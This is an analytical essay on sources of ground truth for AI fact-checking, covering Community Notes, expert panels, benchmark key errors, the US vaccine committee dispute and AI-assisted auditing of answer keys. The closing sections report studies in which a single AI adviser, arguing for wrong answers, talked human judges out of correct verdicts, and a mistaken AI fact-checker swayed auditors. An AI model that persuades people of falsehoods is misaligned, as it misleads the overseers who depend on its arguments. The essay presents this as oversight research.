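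X's rules also keep the public from seeing notes that say a post is accurate, though contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Community Notes therefore doesn't help readers who wrongly doubt an accurate post, and an answer key made from displayed notes would contain no verdicts that a post is accurate. Fact-checkers' archives would fill only some of this gap, because by Wack and Warren's count, 39 fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers, was an exception and rated 74% of claims as true. A developer could commission verdicts in the same way, starting from what users ask.

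### Why the most divisive claims get no verdict

In the days after Los Angeles' mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late count of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. The claim was demonstrably false. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because raters couldn't agree.

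A true note on X stays hidden if one camp dislikes it enough, even when nobody manipulates the ratings. The more a claim matters to one side, the fewer votes its correction will get from that side. X's software also blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, according to R Street Institute.

Wack and Warren's figures for different subjects fit this explanation. The last column is calculated from the other two.

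| Subject of the post | Someone wrote a note | X displayed a note | Displayed, as a share of posts with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 13% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
| Economy and business | 11.1% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 34% |

Contributors annotated a fifth of the political posts, a higher share than for most subjects, yet those posts were the least likely to end up with a displayed note. Some of the gap may exist because political posts attract more bad notes, or more notes that defend the post and so can't appear.

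Writing more notes on a post doesn't necessarily get one displayed. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the post with the most notes is from August 2023, when Donald Trump shared his police mugshot with the words "Election Interference". Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, and X displayed none. The researchers suggest that competing notes may divide raters' attention, so that no single note gets enough support. The caption is also closer to an opinion than a checkable claim, and some raters may reasonably have thought it needed no note.

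The pattern also appears outside the United States. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes with data on political divisions in 13 countries and concluded that Community Notes undermoderates polarizing content by design, creating risks in electoral processes. Chuai and colleagues found that published notes were more likely to disappear later if they were on posts by left-leaning authors than if they were on posts by right-leaning ones.

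Like an archive of fact-checks, a training set of displayed notes would therefore contain few of the disputes that lead a developer to look for an outside arbiter. But the ratings on blocked notes could still show which claims are contested. If hundreds of people on one side approve of a note and hundreds on the other reject it, the developer can send the claim to an arbiter who doesn't need both camps to agree.

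### How far notes depend on fact-checkers

Contributors do some of their own research but also rely on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) examined the sources cited in 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. The study also compared 8,000 helpful notes, half of which cited a fact-check. Of the notes that did, 44% dealt with a conspiracy theory or another broad narrative, compared with 22% of those that didn't.

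Only 7% of helpful notes link to a professional fact-check, and on these figures most could have been written without one to link to. Borenstein and colleagues' conclusion that successful notes rely "heavily" on fact-checking therefore seems too strong. Notes with such links are rated higher, but that doesn't prove the links made them better, because fact-checkers prefer claims that they can settle. Counting links does understate the reliance, though, because it misses contributors who read a fact-check and then cite the study or court record it led them to. If fact-checkers closed, the crowd would lose most on conspiracy theories and health claims, which take more research than most volunteers can do.

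Contributors would have to find other sources. English notes already cite X, Wikipedia and YouTube more than any other sites, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, and volunteers or ordinary users produce much of the content on them. Official sources are not always a safe substitute. The CDC's website is among the 100 sites that notes cite most often, but since November 2025 contributors have not been able to use its page on autism to rebut the claim that vaccines cause it.

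This dependence matters to any developer who plans to check one arbiter against another. If a fact-checker and a crowd agree, but the crowd's note cites the fact-checker, the developer has only one independent verdict.

### Meta's version

Meta built its own version of Community Notes from X's published code and changed some rules. Every note must include a link, and AI systems can't submit notes, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. A post with a note keeps its full reach, whereas a post that fact-checkers rated false lost some.

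In September 2026 Meta announced that it had 1.4 million contributors to Community Notes, who had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million posts that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. Mündges speaks for European fact-checkers, and the comparison overstates how much work they did, because Meta's software copied each fact-check onto every matching post. A note applies to only one post, so if 500 pages publish the same false story, the crowd has to write and approve 500 notes. An AI developer could avoid this weakness by matching one note to every question about the same claim.

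Meta told Indicator that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme. This claim is consistent with the 3.0% figure for Instagram if contributors mostly write about things that fact-checkers would not have chosen.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since Meta dropped its fact-checkers. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed 6,519 notes that Meta had displayed in the month before. About a quarter of them, 1,669, were about American politics, and some corrected politicians' false claims. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Someone who built an answer key by treating every displayed note as a verdict on a factual claim would include many remarks that are neither true nor false.

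Mantzarlis had to collect the notes from a data feed behind a web page on which Meta shows about 40 recent ones. Meta had told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, including ratings and the history of each note. It hasn't done so, and it declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis. Outsiders can check how X scores notes, but not how Meta does.

### Where the Oversight Board would not introduce notes

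Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it takes Community Notes abroad. The Board replied on 26 March 2026. It did not assess how well the notes work in the United States, and because Meta gave it only summary figures in confidence, it relied mainly on research about X. It advised Meta to:

- leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until it can show that it protects contributors' identities
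- leave out countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work
- stay out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and those where people face persistent obstacles to getting online
- hold off before and during major elections if political institutions are at risk and its safeguards are inadequate
- wait where it can't yet handle the local languages.

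Delay is one reason for the advice on crises. At the height of the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

The Board also urged "extreme caution" in countries where several social divisions overlap, because X's algorithm places everyone on a single scale. One expert told the Board that the software might detect a divide over memes or a football star instead of the one that drives political conflict. A more serious danger is that when two rival groups share a prejudice against a third, the algorithm treats it as common ground.

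For example, suppose a country has two main parties and a religious minority that makes up a tenth of each party's supporters. Someone writes a misleading note about the minority. Everyone in the majority rates it 1, and everyone in the minority rates it 0. The average rating is 0.9 in both parties, which looks like broad agreement on a scale that runs from one party to the other. With the global mean of 0.2 and leniency of 0.1 from the earlier worked example, the note scores 0.6, and the public sees it. If the scale had run from the majority to the minority, the note would have scored 0.2 on the same ratings and stayed hidden.

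South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that this happens on X in India, where religion, caste, language and ethnicity all divide people. The Board said it couldn't tell how common the problem was. Some experts replied that the algorithm was meant only to find limited areas of agreement, not to represent every division in a society. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the single scale captures the main political divide in the countries they studied. That largely resolves the worry about memes, but minorities can still lose out even when the scale captures the main divide.

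Specialists in bridging algorithms told the Board that there is no technical obstacle to using several scales. A company that hires its own raters could also recruit them from named groups and require approval from each. It would then have to decide which groups get a veto, which is a political decision that a company with users worldwide would have to make for each country. Each added group would also make it more likely that no verdict is approved.

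The Board wanted Meta to report every six months on its criteria for expansion and show how it had applied them to each country. In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated that June, Meta said it was implementing the recommendation "in part". It promised to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", but did not commit to a six-monthly schedule or name any country it would leave out.

Three months later, Meta began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Users can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes for now, and professional fact-checkers are still working. Testing before launch is in line with the Board's advice, but one of the countries is Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled its critics. Contributors who rate notes there create a record of their political judgments even if the notes never appear. Mündges points out that Meta hasn't said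 what publication rate or speed would count as success, or what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

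## Expert panels

An expert panel can always give a verdict because someone has the job of settling disagreements, whereas a crowd system that needs both camps to agree often gives none on the most divisive claims. Experts can also judge claims that most volunteers can't check, such as whether a calculation in theoretical physics is right.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

An organiser chooses the panel's members and gives them a written standard for what counts as true. Each member judges the claim alone, and the panel settles any disagreements afterwards. If the members talked first, they might follow the most senior or confident person, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

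The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote. It is quick, and anyone can check the count, but if the answer key doesn't record the votes, a three-to-two verdict looks the same as a unanimous one.

The organiser can instead send split verdicts to a senior adjudicator, who reads both sides' reasons and decides. Suppose two experts are each right about 80% of true-or-false claims and err independently. They will both be right on 64% of claims and both wrong on 4%, and the adjudicator will decide the other 32%. If the adjudicator is also right 80% of the time, the panel's verdicts will be right about 90% of the time, the same as with a third vote. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time raises that to 93%. So a senior adjudicator is worth the money only if seniority comes with better judgment. Even a perfect adjudicator would never see the 4% of claims that both experts get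 wrong.

In a *Delphi process*, members answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and members can then revise their answers. This repeats for several rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. In an early experiment, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds they were much closer together, though nobody could check whether they were closer to the truth.

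In a Delphi panel, anonymity keeps members from deferring to rank, but they may still move their answers towards the middle just because it is the middle. The method suits estimates and judgment calls, where there is nothing to look up. If an afternoon's research could settle a claim, doing the research is faster than running several rounds of questionnaires.

### Two tiers of experts in NewsBench

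NewsBench comes from Forum AI, a company that uses experts to evaluate AI systems. Wilde and colleagues first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. They turned the answers into guidelines, had a second tier of specialists test them, and revised them until agreement stopped improving. Specialists with fact-checking experience led the writing of the standard for factual claims.

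The specialists labelled about 2,500 items. At least two of them judged each item in the final test sets, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. Forum AI chose specialists with different professional backgrounds and outlooks because it thought nobody would trust a panel that seemed to speak for one side.

Experts are too expensive to mark every answer from every new model, so Forum AI also built AI judges. It gave a model the guidelines, compared the model's verdicts with the experts', changed the instructions where they differed, and repeated this. The table shows how often the experts agreed with one another and how well the AI judges matched the final key, measured by F1. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses something or raises a false alarm.

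| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge's match with the key (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether an answer was neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Whether an outlet was state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Which way a slanted answer leaned | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Whether a claim was true | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Wilde and colleagues recorded the experts' reasoning and concluded that most of the disagreement about claims came from how strictly the experts applied the standard, not from different views of the facts. In their example, the verdict on a claim about what "most states" say of the UN Security Council depends on how many states count as "most".

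This explanation is plausible, but they give only that one example and don't say how many disagreements it covers. They could test it by having experts write down their findings before giving a verdict. If the findings matched but the verdicts didn't, strictness would be the cause.

The rule that ambiguous claims count as true was meant to guide experts when they were in doubt. But they still had to decide whether a contradiction was clear enough to call a claim false, so the rule mostly changed where they disagreed. "True" in this key also covers both well-supported claims and claims that nobody could settle. The CDC's statement that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism might well be marked true, because evidence that clearly contradicts it is hard to find. A model trained on such a key could learn that a claim is true until someone disproves it.

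The final key also depends heavily on the senior experts. Two specialists disagreed on about a fifth of the claims, and for each of these the key records what one senior expert decided. These are also the claims for which a developer most needs a panel.

The AI judge for claims was too strict. Judging by its scores, it rejected about a quarter of the test claims that experts had passed, although senior fact-checkers later reviewed many of these rejections and found most of them defensible. The test claims were probably much harder than usual, because when Forum AI ran the judge on four chatbots in May 2026, it flagged only 0.85% to 4.3% of their claims. An answer fails if even one of its claims is flagged. Under that rule, 91% of ChatGPT's answers passed, compared with only 59% of Claude's. Claude's answers had more chances to fail because they contained more claims on average (17 against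 14).

Wilde and colleagues argue that AI companies are badly placed to evaluate their own products. They are right, but Forum AI also has an interest in showing that expert panels work. It publishes the poor figure of 0.39 along with the good ones, but it keeps the full flowcharts for judging neutrality private, so outsiders can't apply the standard themselves.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

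NewsBench's experts looked for their own evidence, so some of them may have disagreed because they found different things. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) mostly removed this difference by giving everyone who judged a claim the same list of up to ten web pages. Its 1,913 claims came from chatbots' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance. Three annotators from a professional annotation company, who were not subject experts, judged each claim. Each judgment took about three minutes, and the three judgments for a claim cost about $7.50 in total.

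Two other people then rechecked 50 of the claims, seeing only the passage the original verdict was based on. On 94% of these claims, both agreed with the original verdict.

It is tempting to compare this 94% with NewsBench's 0.39, but the first is raw agreement and the second is alpha. On the same scale the gap is smaller, though still large:

| | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| NewsBench, claims | about 80% | 0.39 |
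| Japanese recheck | 94% | about 0.9 |

The 80% and the 0.9 are estimates that assume each sample had a typical mix of true and false claims. The 94% is based on only 50 claims, so it could easily be ten points too high.

The recheck was also an easier task, because whoever picked the passage had already done the research. The two rechecks mainly show that people read a short passage in the same way. An experiment with AI models in the same study suggests that judges differ mainly in how well they find the evidence. When Niwa and colleagues gave six models the deciding passage, their scores differed by at most 0.08. When the models had to find it among several pages, their scores differed by up to 0.25. People may behave similarly, but the study didn't test that.

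If the organiser supplies a panel's evidence, their choice of sources can settle a dispute before any member sees the claim. Niwa and colleagues allowed pages from 1,397 web domains that some outside institution had vetted, including the Japanese government's. An American version of that list would presumably include the CDC's website, and therefore the agency's new page on autism.

Cost limits how many claims either kind of panel can check. At $7.50 per claim, checking an answer with 17 claims would cost about $128, and senior journalists charge more than annotators.

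### Mistakes in keys that experts wrote

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard questions, most of them written by academic specialists. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, audited the chemistry and biology questions that didn't involve images. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. The exam's organisers later had experts recheck questions in chemistry, biology and health, and put the figure at about 18%. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it may not be a gas.

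The high error rate may be largely due to how the organisers chose questions. They accepted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong answer in the key nearly always meets that condition. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers in the key, and the models can answer 85% of the other 950. All 50 flawed questions are accepted, but only about 142 of the others are. The error rate rises from 5% in the submissions to 26% in the exam.

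Experts also disagree about how to mark answers. For HealthBench (2025), a test of chatbots' health advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write marking criteria. Physicians also judged whether answers met some of these criteria, and they disagreed so much that GPT-4.1, used as a grader, matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did on five of the test's seven themes. A model that loses marks on a criterion written by only one physician may have made a medical error, or it may just have departed from that physician's usual practice.

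As models improve, mistakes in the experts' answer key account for a larger share of the models' recorded errors. Suppose a key to 100 questions has five wrong answers, and two models both answer those five questions correctly. If the weaker model gets 45 other questions wrong, the key's mistakes account for five of its 50 recorded errors. If the stronger model gets only one other question wrong, they account for five of its six. A developer who never rechecked the key would count the experts' mistakes as the model's.

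### How can a non-expert choose between experts?

A developer who hires a panel has to decide who the experts are, usually without being one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* A novice who hears two experts disagree can't check their claims directly, because doing so takes the knowledge that the novice lacks. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice could use instead:

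- **Arguments.** The novice can watch a debate and see who answers the other's objections. This may reward quick and fluent speakers over correct ones.
- **Other experts.** If most people in the field side with one expert, that is a reason to believe that expert, provided they reached their views independently.
- **Credentials.** Degrees and posts show that other experts once approved of someone. But a rival school of thought can award its own credentials, and a degree in one field says little about another.
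- **Interests and biases.** Someone whose income depends on an answer is less trustworthy about it. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to notice.
- **Track record.** The novice can find out how often each expert has been right before. Goldman thinks this may be the best evidence of the five.

Track records help people judge experts because some claims that only an expert could make later become easy for anyone to check. A novice can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will be, but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Many contested facts never become that easy to check, or do so only after decades.

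Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. A follower's agreement adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. A novice who starts out undecided and hears from an expert who is right 80% of the time should be 80% confident in the expert's view. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view independently, the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. If other experts merely repeat the first, it should stay at 80%, however many there are. So a developer can't settle a dispute simply by counting the medical societies on each side, because the societies on one side may all be relying on the same review of the evidence.

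A developer can do more than Goldman's novice by testing candidates on claims from a few years ago that later events have settled, then hiring those who do best. A senior title can't replace this test, since experts checking claims unaided have scored as low as 60.8%. But judging the claims that were easiest to settle may take different skills from judging those that are still open.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

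Americans have argued for a year and a half about the credentials and interests of the members of their official vaccine panel. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the CDC since 1964, and insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He named the first replacements two days later.

Kennedy wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. The vaccine later came off the market because of severe side effects.

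The health department also gave another reason: President Biden's administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new government could not have chosen a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025). This complaint is about control, not conflicts of interest, and one purpose of fixed terms is to slow down a new government.

A study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that the committee's yearly rate of reported conflicts fell from 42.8% to 5% between 2000 and 2024, according to The Sun. Only one of the 17 dismissed members had declared a potential conflict, Think Global Health reported. Members with a conflict had to abstain from votes on the product concerned, the manufacturer's other products and competing vaccines, as CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members* explains. Peter Lurie, who co-wrote the *JAMA* study, said Kennedy was right that conflicts are an important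 issue but wrong that they were present at substantial levels (quoted in CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*).

These figures depend on what members chose to disclose, and Kennedy pointed to a 2009 audit that found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. But that audit covered forms from 2007 and all of the CDC's advisory bodies, so it is weak evidence about the people he dismissed. He also charged more broadly that working with industry had left even honest members with a "narrow pro-industry orthodoxy." Disclosure forms could not confirm or refute that charge. It would apply to almost anyone who has spent a career developing or testing vaccines, and a panel that excludes all of them will be short of people who know the subject.

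Critics say this is what happened. The dismissed members, who have an obvious stake, wrote in *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices at a Crossroads* (2025) that the change could reverse the achievements of American vaccine policy. Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions* quotes them as saying that removing everyone at once had undermined the committee's ability to function.

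At its first meeting, the new panel heard an anti-vaccine advocate warn about thimerosal, a preservative in a few flu vaccines. PBS reported that the panel didn't hear from CDC staff whose analysis had found no link between thimerosal and neurodevelopmental disorders. The panel recommended removing the preservative, although some members acknowledged there was no proof of harm.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge largely sided with them. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The government had argued that all of them held advanced degrees and had expertise in a range of fields. Murphy accepted that many were experts in something, but the law requires such committees to be fairly balanced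 for the work they do, which in this case is on vaccines.

He also compared the selection procedures. Choosing members used to take about two years, with an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's department chose its members in less than four months.

Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and the new committee's votes on thimerosal, COVID-19 vaccines and hepatitis B. He also suspended a January decision, made without consulting the committee, to cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. The ruling is preliminary and means only that the medical groups are likely to win.

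The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it said it had asked Murphy to suspend no more members than necessary to correct an imbalance. Some of the appeal judges also had doubts. At the hearing on 6 October, their chief judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

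The committee has not met since the March ruling. It still couldn't meet as of 10 November, and the health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), whose publisher is one of the groups suing. A new charter from June also narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. So far, the court's remedy has left the committee issuing no verdicts in place of the disputed ones. For instance, the CDC has not discussed seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024, a former CDC director told a conference that IDSA Reporter covered.

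### What should a model that defers to officials do now?

Suppose a developer had told its chatbot in 2024 to follow the CDC's advice on vaccines, a sensible way for the developer to avoid ruling on medical questions itself. Until December 2025, the chatbot would have told new parents that every baby should get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Then it would have said that when the mother had tested negative, parents should decide for themselves. After March 2026 it would have returned to its first answer because of a court ruling, not a new medical finding.

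Part of the problem is that the instruction treats several questions as one. The CDC's website is still a good place to look up what the agency currently recommends, which parents need to know because insurance coverage depends on it. How well the vaccine protects a newborn is a medical fact, and a committee's vote doesn't change it. Whether every baby should get the vaccine at birth is partly a judgment about how to weigh a small risk to many children against a serious risk to a few. A chatbot can report the official advice with its date, then say what the studies found and where medical societies disagree with the government.

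The developer still has to decide when an official body's word is no longer enough to settle a medical fact. It could write down conditions in advance. For example, the chatbot would defer to a panel only if most members have worked on the subject, the panel publishes the evidence it considered, and nobody has replaced all the members at once. If a panel failed any of these conditions, the chatbot would treat its verdict as one view among several.

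This returns some of the decision to the developer, who has to judge whether a condition has failed. But that question is narrower than whether vaccines are safe, and outsiders can check the answer against public records. Waiting for a court to decide would be more neutral, but Murphy's ruling came nine months after the dismissals. The conditions also have to apply whichever way a new panel leans. If a health secretary with the opposite views had dismissed 17 vaccine sceptics and appointed 15 supporters in two days, the developer should have withdrawn its deference just as quickly.

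The obvious alternative is to rely on medical societies, several of which now publish their own vaccine schedules. They have more relevant expertise than the panel Murphy suspended. But some are parties to the lawsuit, and the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians called their recommendations "a Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee.

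### When a developer picks and pays the panel

An AI developer has more power over its own panel than Kennedy had over the vaccine committee. It can choose the members, write the standard, appoint the adjudicator and decide whether anyone sees the results, so it can influence the panel's conclusions without telling anyone what to conclude.

If 60% of the qualified experts on a question hold one view and 40% hold the other, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five will hold the minority view 32% of the time. A developer that commissions three such panels and publishes whichever result it likes best has a 68% chance of getting at least one that supports the minority view, even though every expert is honest.

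Payment affects a panel's verdicts more slowly. Experts who want more work have a reason to avoid verdicts that annoy the client, especially on questions about the client's own products. A company that supplies panels is in much the same position as Meta's fact-checkers, since a large customer can decline to renew its contract. A developer that writes a test with its own panel, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, can also publish its own models' scores on it.

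A developer could reduce these risks by drawing members at random from a list that someone else compiled, paying them in full before they start and giving them fixed terms. It could also announce each panel before it meets and publish all the votes, including dissents, so that outsiders would notice if a result went missing. The medical groups could challenge Kennedy's appointments because a federal law requires panels that advise the government to be balanced and to keep a public record of how they work. Users would have no comparable right if a developer replaced all its experts, and they might never learn that it had done so.

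## Letting models and outsiders challenge the answer key

Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that publishers freeze the answer keys of AI tests at release and that later tests copy them, mistakes included. A developer could instead keep the key open to dispute. Anyone who thought a verdict was wrong, including the maker of the model being tested, could submit evidence, and an arbiter would compare it with the case for the existing verdict.

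For example, SciFact, a test of scientific fact-checking, labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The study behind that label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. An AI fact-checker called the claim false because a rare mutation in the same gene raises the risk. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert reviewers agreed with the AI, though ordinary scoring would have marked its answer wrong.

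### How audit-then-score works

Huang and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon built a procedure called *audit-then-score* to check claims in deep research reports. These reports are long literature reviews that AI systems write from many sources.

1. Initial label. An expert gives each claim a verdict and a written rationale.
2. Challenge. An AI fact-checker judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
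3. Audit. An auditor compares the two rationales and accepts the challenge if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. Revision. Each accepted challenge replaces the old verdict and rationale.
5. New version. The maintainers release the revised key with a list of the changes.
6. Scoring. Only then do they score the challenger, against the new version.

To test this, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the fields they would check, such as public health and control theory. Each student checked about 40 claims in each of three reports. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, so there were probably only five students.

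The 621 claims included 143 hidden ones with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by putting a mistake into a real sentence. In one, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. The other 23 were true, narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The students confirmed 99.3% of the answers after learning how the researchers had made the hidden claims.

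| Round | What the students did | Hidden claims judged correctly | Share of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged the claims alone | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | Audited a simple search agent running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| 2 | Audited the researchers' own fact-checker, running on GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | Audited the same fact-checker, running on GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

The rise to 90.9% therefore took three rounds of auditing, as Huang and colleagues make clear in the published version. Some accounts say four because they count the unaided round.

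The 60.8% mainly shows that specialists overlook subtle errors in long reports. The students got 56 of the 143 hidden claims wrong. Only 23 of the 143 were true, so at least 33 of the wrong answers must have been planted errors that the students missed. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, but the students didn't know that most of the hidden claims were false. They would probably score higher on ordinary claims from these reports, of which only 27% were unsupported.

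The students' role changed between rounds, but the AI also improved each time, and by the end the students had reviewed the same claims up to four times. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an AI's help. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* credits the change of role, because an expert working from scratch must find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases. That is plausible, but some of the gain must come from rechecking the claims and having a capable AI to help with the research.

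The first audit shows more clearly what the students added. These counts are worked out from the published percentages.

| Before the first audit | Hidden claims | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students had been right about 87 claims and the AI about 104. After the audit, the students were right about 115, so they did more than copy the AI.

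### How often is the challenger right?

The senior fact-checkers at NewsBench reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. Wilde and colleagues report that 60% of the judge's verdicts on these claims were either correct or pointed to real ambiguity. They don't separate the two, so it is unclear how many of the experts' verdicts were wrong. They also say that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were defensible, but that figure includes claims the experts had called false too, so it is less informative about disputes.

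Other teams have used models to pick out suspect answers. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, a trial run with AI models flagged 462 questions for experts to recheck. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity tests. The audit flagged a question whenever at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An AI checked those flags, and people who reviewed 50 of its decisions confirmed 46. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every time.

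| Test | Cases reviewed | Question or key at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | 998 | 24% |
| IslamicTurathBench | 462 | 24% |
| NewsBench | Over 200 | Up to 60% |
| Four physics tests | 250 | 57% |

In another 38% of the physics cases, the grader failed to recognise the model's correct answer, often because the model had written the same formula differently. Only 12 of the 250 cases were real mistakes by the model.

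These success rates vary too much for a developer to accept challenges automatically, even when most models agree. The cybersecurity key was right in 653 of the 998 cases and wrong in 238. Replacing the key's answer with the models' most common answer each time would have added far more mistakes than it removed.

### A persuasive challenger can be wrong

An arbiter may accept an argument for changing a verdict because it is fluent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people resist such arguments on a subject they already have strong views about. The study used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

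Each judge gave a first verdict and then talked to AI advisers for three rounds. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
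| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues' headline figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, is the gap between their final accuracy with debate and with a single adviser. About half of that gap arose because the single adviser made those judges less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

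The single adviser's results suggest that an appeals process could often overturn correct answers. When the adviser argued against a judge's first verdict, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. In debates, only 12% to 20% of judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer, depending on how confident they had been.

In DeepFact's first audit, a mistaken AI talked students out of a correct verdict on 4 of 23 claims, or 17%, which is close to the figure for debates. The comparison is rough, since that AI was trying to be right and the single adviser was told to persuade. But the DeepFact auditors also saw an argument for the existing verdict. If a key contains only verdicts, an auditor who hears a challenge is in the same position as a judge with one adviser. Recording the rationale for each verdict gives auditors the other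 side, and for important disputes a developer could also assign a second model to defend the existing answer.

Debate is far from a complete solution. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people, scientific topics unfamiliar to most of them and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser didn't help. With two answers to choose from, 58% is not much better than guessing. Small groups that voted after the debate reached 62.5%, and discussing the question among themselves did not raise their accuracy further.

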